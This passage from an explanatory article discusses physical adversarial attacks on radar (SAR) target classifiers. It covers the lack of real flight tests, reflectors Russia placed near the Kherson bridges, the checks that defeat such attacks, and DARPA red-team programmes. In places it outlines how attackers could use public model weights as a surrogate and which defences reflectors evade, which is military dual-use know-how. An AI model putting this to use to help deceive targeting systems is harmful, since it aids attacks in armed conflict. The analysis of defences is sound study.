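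Shaya ran no attacks, and the attack studies discussed so far report no results on ATRNet-STAR or SARATR-X, so it is unknown how often a scatterer or reflector attack would succeed against them. There is little reason to expect either to be safe, because adding images doesn't remove the weakness that gradient attacks exploit. Networks trained on far larger collections of photographs have it too. A foundation model could even help the attacker. The weights of SARATR-X are public, and Shaya downloaded them. An attacker who adapts them to his own simulated images would have a surrogate that shares the victim's design, which seemed to help in the experiments by Peng's group.

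### Has anyone tested an attack with a real radar?

Lemeire and colleagues found no validated end-to-end flight test in the literature. In such a test, a radar would fly past a scene containing an object and form an image, which a classifier would mislabel because of the object. Descriptions of individual studies can suggest otherwise. The full title of *SAR-AE-SFP* includes the words "Real Physics domain", but its classifiers processed only images from a ray tracer.

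People have measured only parts of the chain, such as the echo of a lone trihedral and the phase control of the surface Ding's group built. For vehicles, Cranfield University made the Military Ground Target Dataset by imaging scale models of a T-64, a T-72 and a BMP-1, each 1.5 to 1.7 m long (Belloni et al.). The radar swept from 13 to 18 GHz and had a resolution of about 3 cm.

The Cranfield measurements included no attack, but they are a better test of a classifier than MSTAR because the test images had different turret positions and a different laboratory background from the training images. The network classified 92.5 percent of the test images correctly after training with shifted and noisy copies of the training images, and 78.5 percent without them. The model tanks were mostly plastic with metal tracks, so their echoes differ from those of real tanks.

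A laboratory like this could run the missing experiment at small scale by imaging a model without reflectors, with reflectors in the optimised positions, and with the same reflectors in random positions. If the simulated rates of 69.1 percent for optimised reflectors and 7.4 percent for random ones held up, images from ten well-separated directions would usually be enough to tell the two arrangements apart, with about seven errors for the optimised reflectors and one for the random ones. The comparison would also include effects that the simulations leave out, such as interference between the reflectors and the vehicle, or one blocking the other.

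A flight test costs more, mainly because the classifier needs training images from the same radar, taken at several sites. Lemeire and colleagues' search requires images of the same scene from many directions, and they chose MSTAR partly because other public datasets show a scene from fewer directions. But the repeated scene also allows a network to learn the ground.

### Reflectors in war

Armies were using metal to deceive radar long before neural networks. In August 2022, the UK Ministry of Defence reported in its public updates on Ukraine that Russia had put pyramid-shaped radar reflectors in the Dnipro near Kherson, beside the Antonivskyi road bridge and a neighbouring rail bridge that Ukrainian strikes had damaged. The ministry judged that the reflectors were probably meant to hide the bridges from SAR imagery and possibly from missile targeting equipment.

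Reflectors placed in the water near a bridge rely on the same physics as the simulated attacks, but their purpose is different. The bright points they create in a radar image can blur the bridge's outline or suggest a structure where there is none, which could confuse a person, a missile seeker or a program. Whoever placed them needed to know roughly which radar bands the other side used, but nothing about its software. An adversarial arrangement has to cause a particular kind of error in a particular kind of classifier, so it requires much more information about the system it attacks.

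Nobody outside the armed forces involved can say whether the reflectors worked. The guided rockets Ukraine was firing at the bridges steer by satellite navigation and inertial sensors, so the reflectors could not have diverted them in flight and could at most have affected the images used to choose aim points or assess damage. The case shows that an army considered reflectors worth deploying against radar, which makes it more plausible that attacks like the simulated ones would be used in practice, but it provides no success rate to compare with the simulated results.

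### Analysts, second passes and other sensors

The experiments end when the classifier gives a wrong label. When a radar is in use, a specialist may look at the image next, and would have evidence that the attacks mostly don't change. For example, reflectors around a tank don't shorten its shadow, and its position in a column of other tanks is also evidence of what it is.

How the operator uses the classifier determines whether a specialist sees the image. If the classifier sorts thousands of detections and passes on only those labelled as tanks, no one checks a tank labelled as a truck. But a T-72 labelled as a T-62 is still passed on, because both are tanks. Untargeted attacks mostly cause confusions of this kind, so their fooling rate probably overstates how many tanks such a filter would miss.

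A second pass from another direction makes the attack harder. If errors from well-separated directions are independent, the 69.1 percent fooling rate for four reflectors implies that the classifier would be wrong on all three of three passes 33 percent of the time. A majority vote would be right only 23 percent of the time. But the labels would often disagree, which would be a warning. To avoid this, the attacker would have to make every view produce the same wrong label, which the published reflector attack doesn't try to do.

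If the radar repeats the same path, the operator can subtract the earlier image from the later one or compare their phases. Undisturbed ground keeps nearly the same phase between passes, while ground that people have walked or driven over does not. Reflectors that appear beside an already parked vehicle would stand out, but reflectors that arrive with the vehicle would not, because everything there has changed.

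A pattern of reflectors designed for one radar may have little effect on another. At 5.4 GHz, a 0.3 m trihedral has about a third of the radar cross-section it has at 9.6 GHz, and satellite radars in that band usually have coarser resolution. A radar that measures all four combinations of transmitted and received polarisation could also pick out the reflectors, because a trihedral facing the radar returns horizontally and vertically polarised waves in phase and almost nothing in the crossed channels, whereas a vehicle returns a mixture. The MSTAR radar, however, recorded only one combination.

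A photograph is the simplest check on a radar identification. At a resolution of 0.3 m, which the best commercial satellites reach, a tank is about 23 pixels long and 10 wide, usually enough to tell it from a truck. Cloud and darkness prevent this check, and radar is most useful in those conditions, so an attacker might choose them.

Shaya's proposal needs no other sensor. The operator always knows the angle at which the radar took an image, so the system can compare that angle with the closest one among the reference images of each candidate vehicle and send the image to an analyst when the gap is large. This would catch many accidental errors, but not reflectors that fool the classifier at an angle close to one in the reference images.

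### Official testing

DARPA, which helped fund MSTAR, has also funded work on attacks against military AI. Its programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), announced in 2019, supported theory, defences and shared tools for evaluating them. A later programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), aims to build a red team (a group that attacks its own side's systems to find weaknesses) for AI that the military intends to use in the field. Neither programme is specific to radar.

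Unlike university groups, a red team of this kind could place reflectors in front of a military radar and run the images through the classifier its operators use. It would have reason to keep the results secret, since an opponent could use published success rates to choose which arrangement to copy. The lack of a published flight test is therefore weak evidence that no one has run one.
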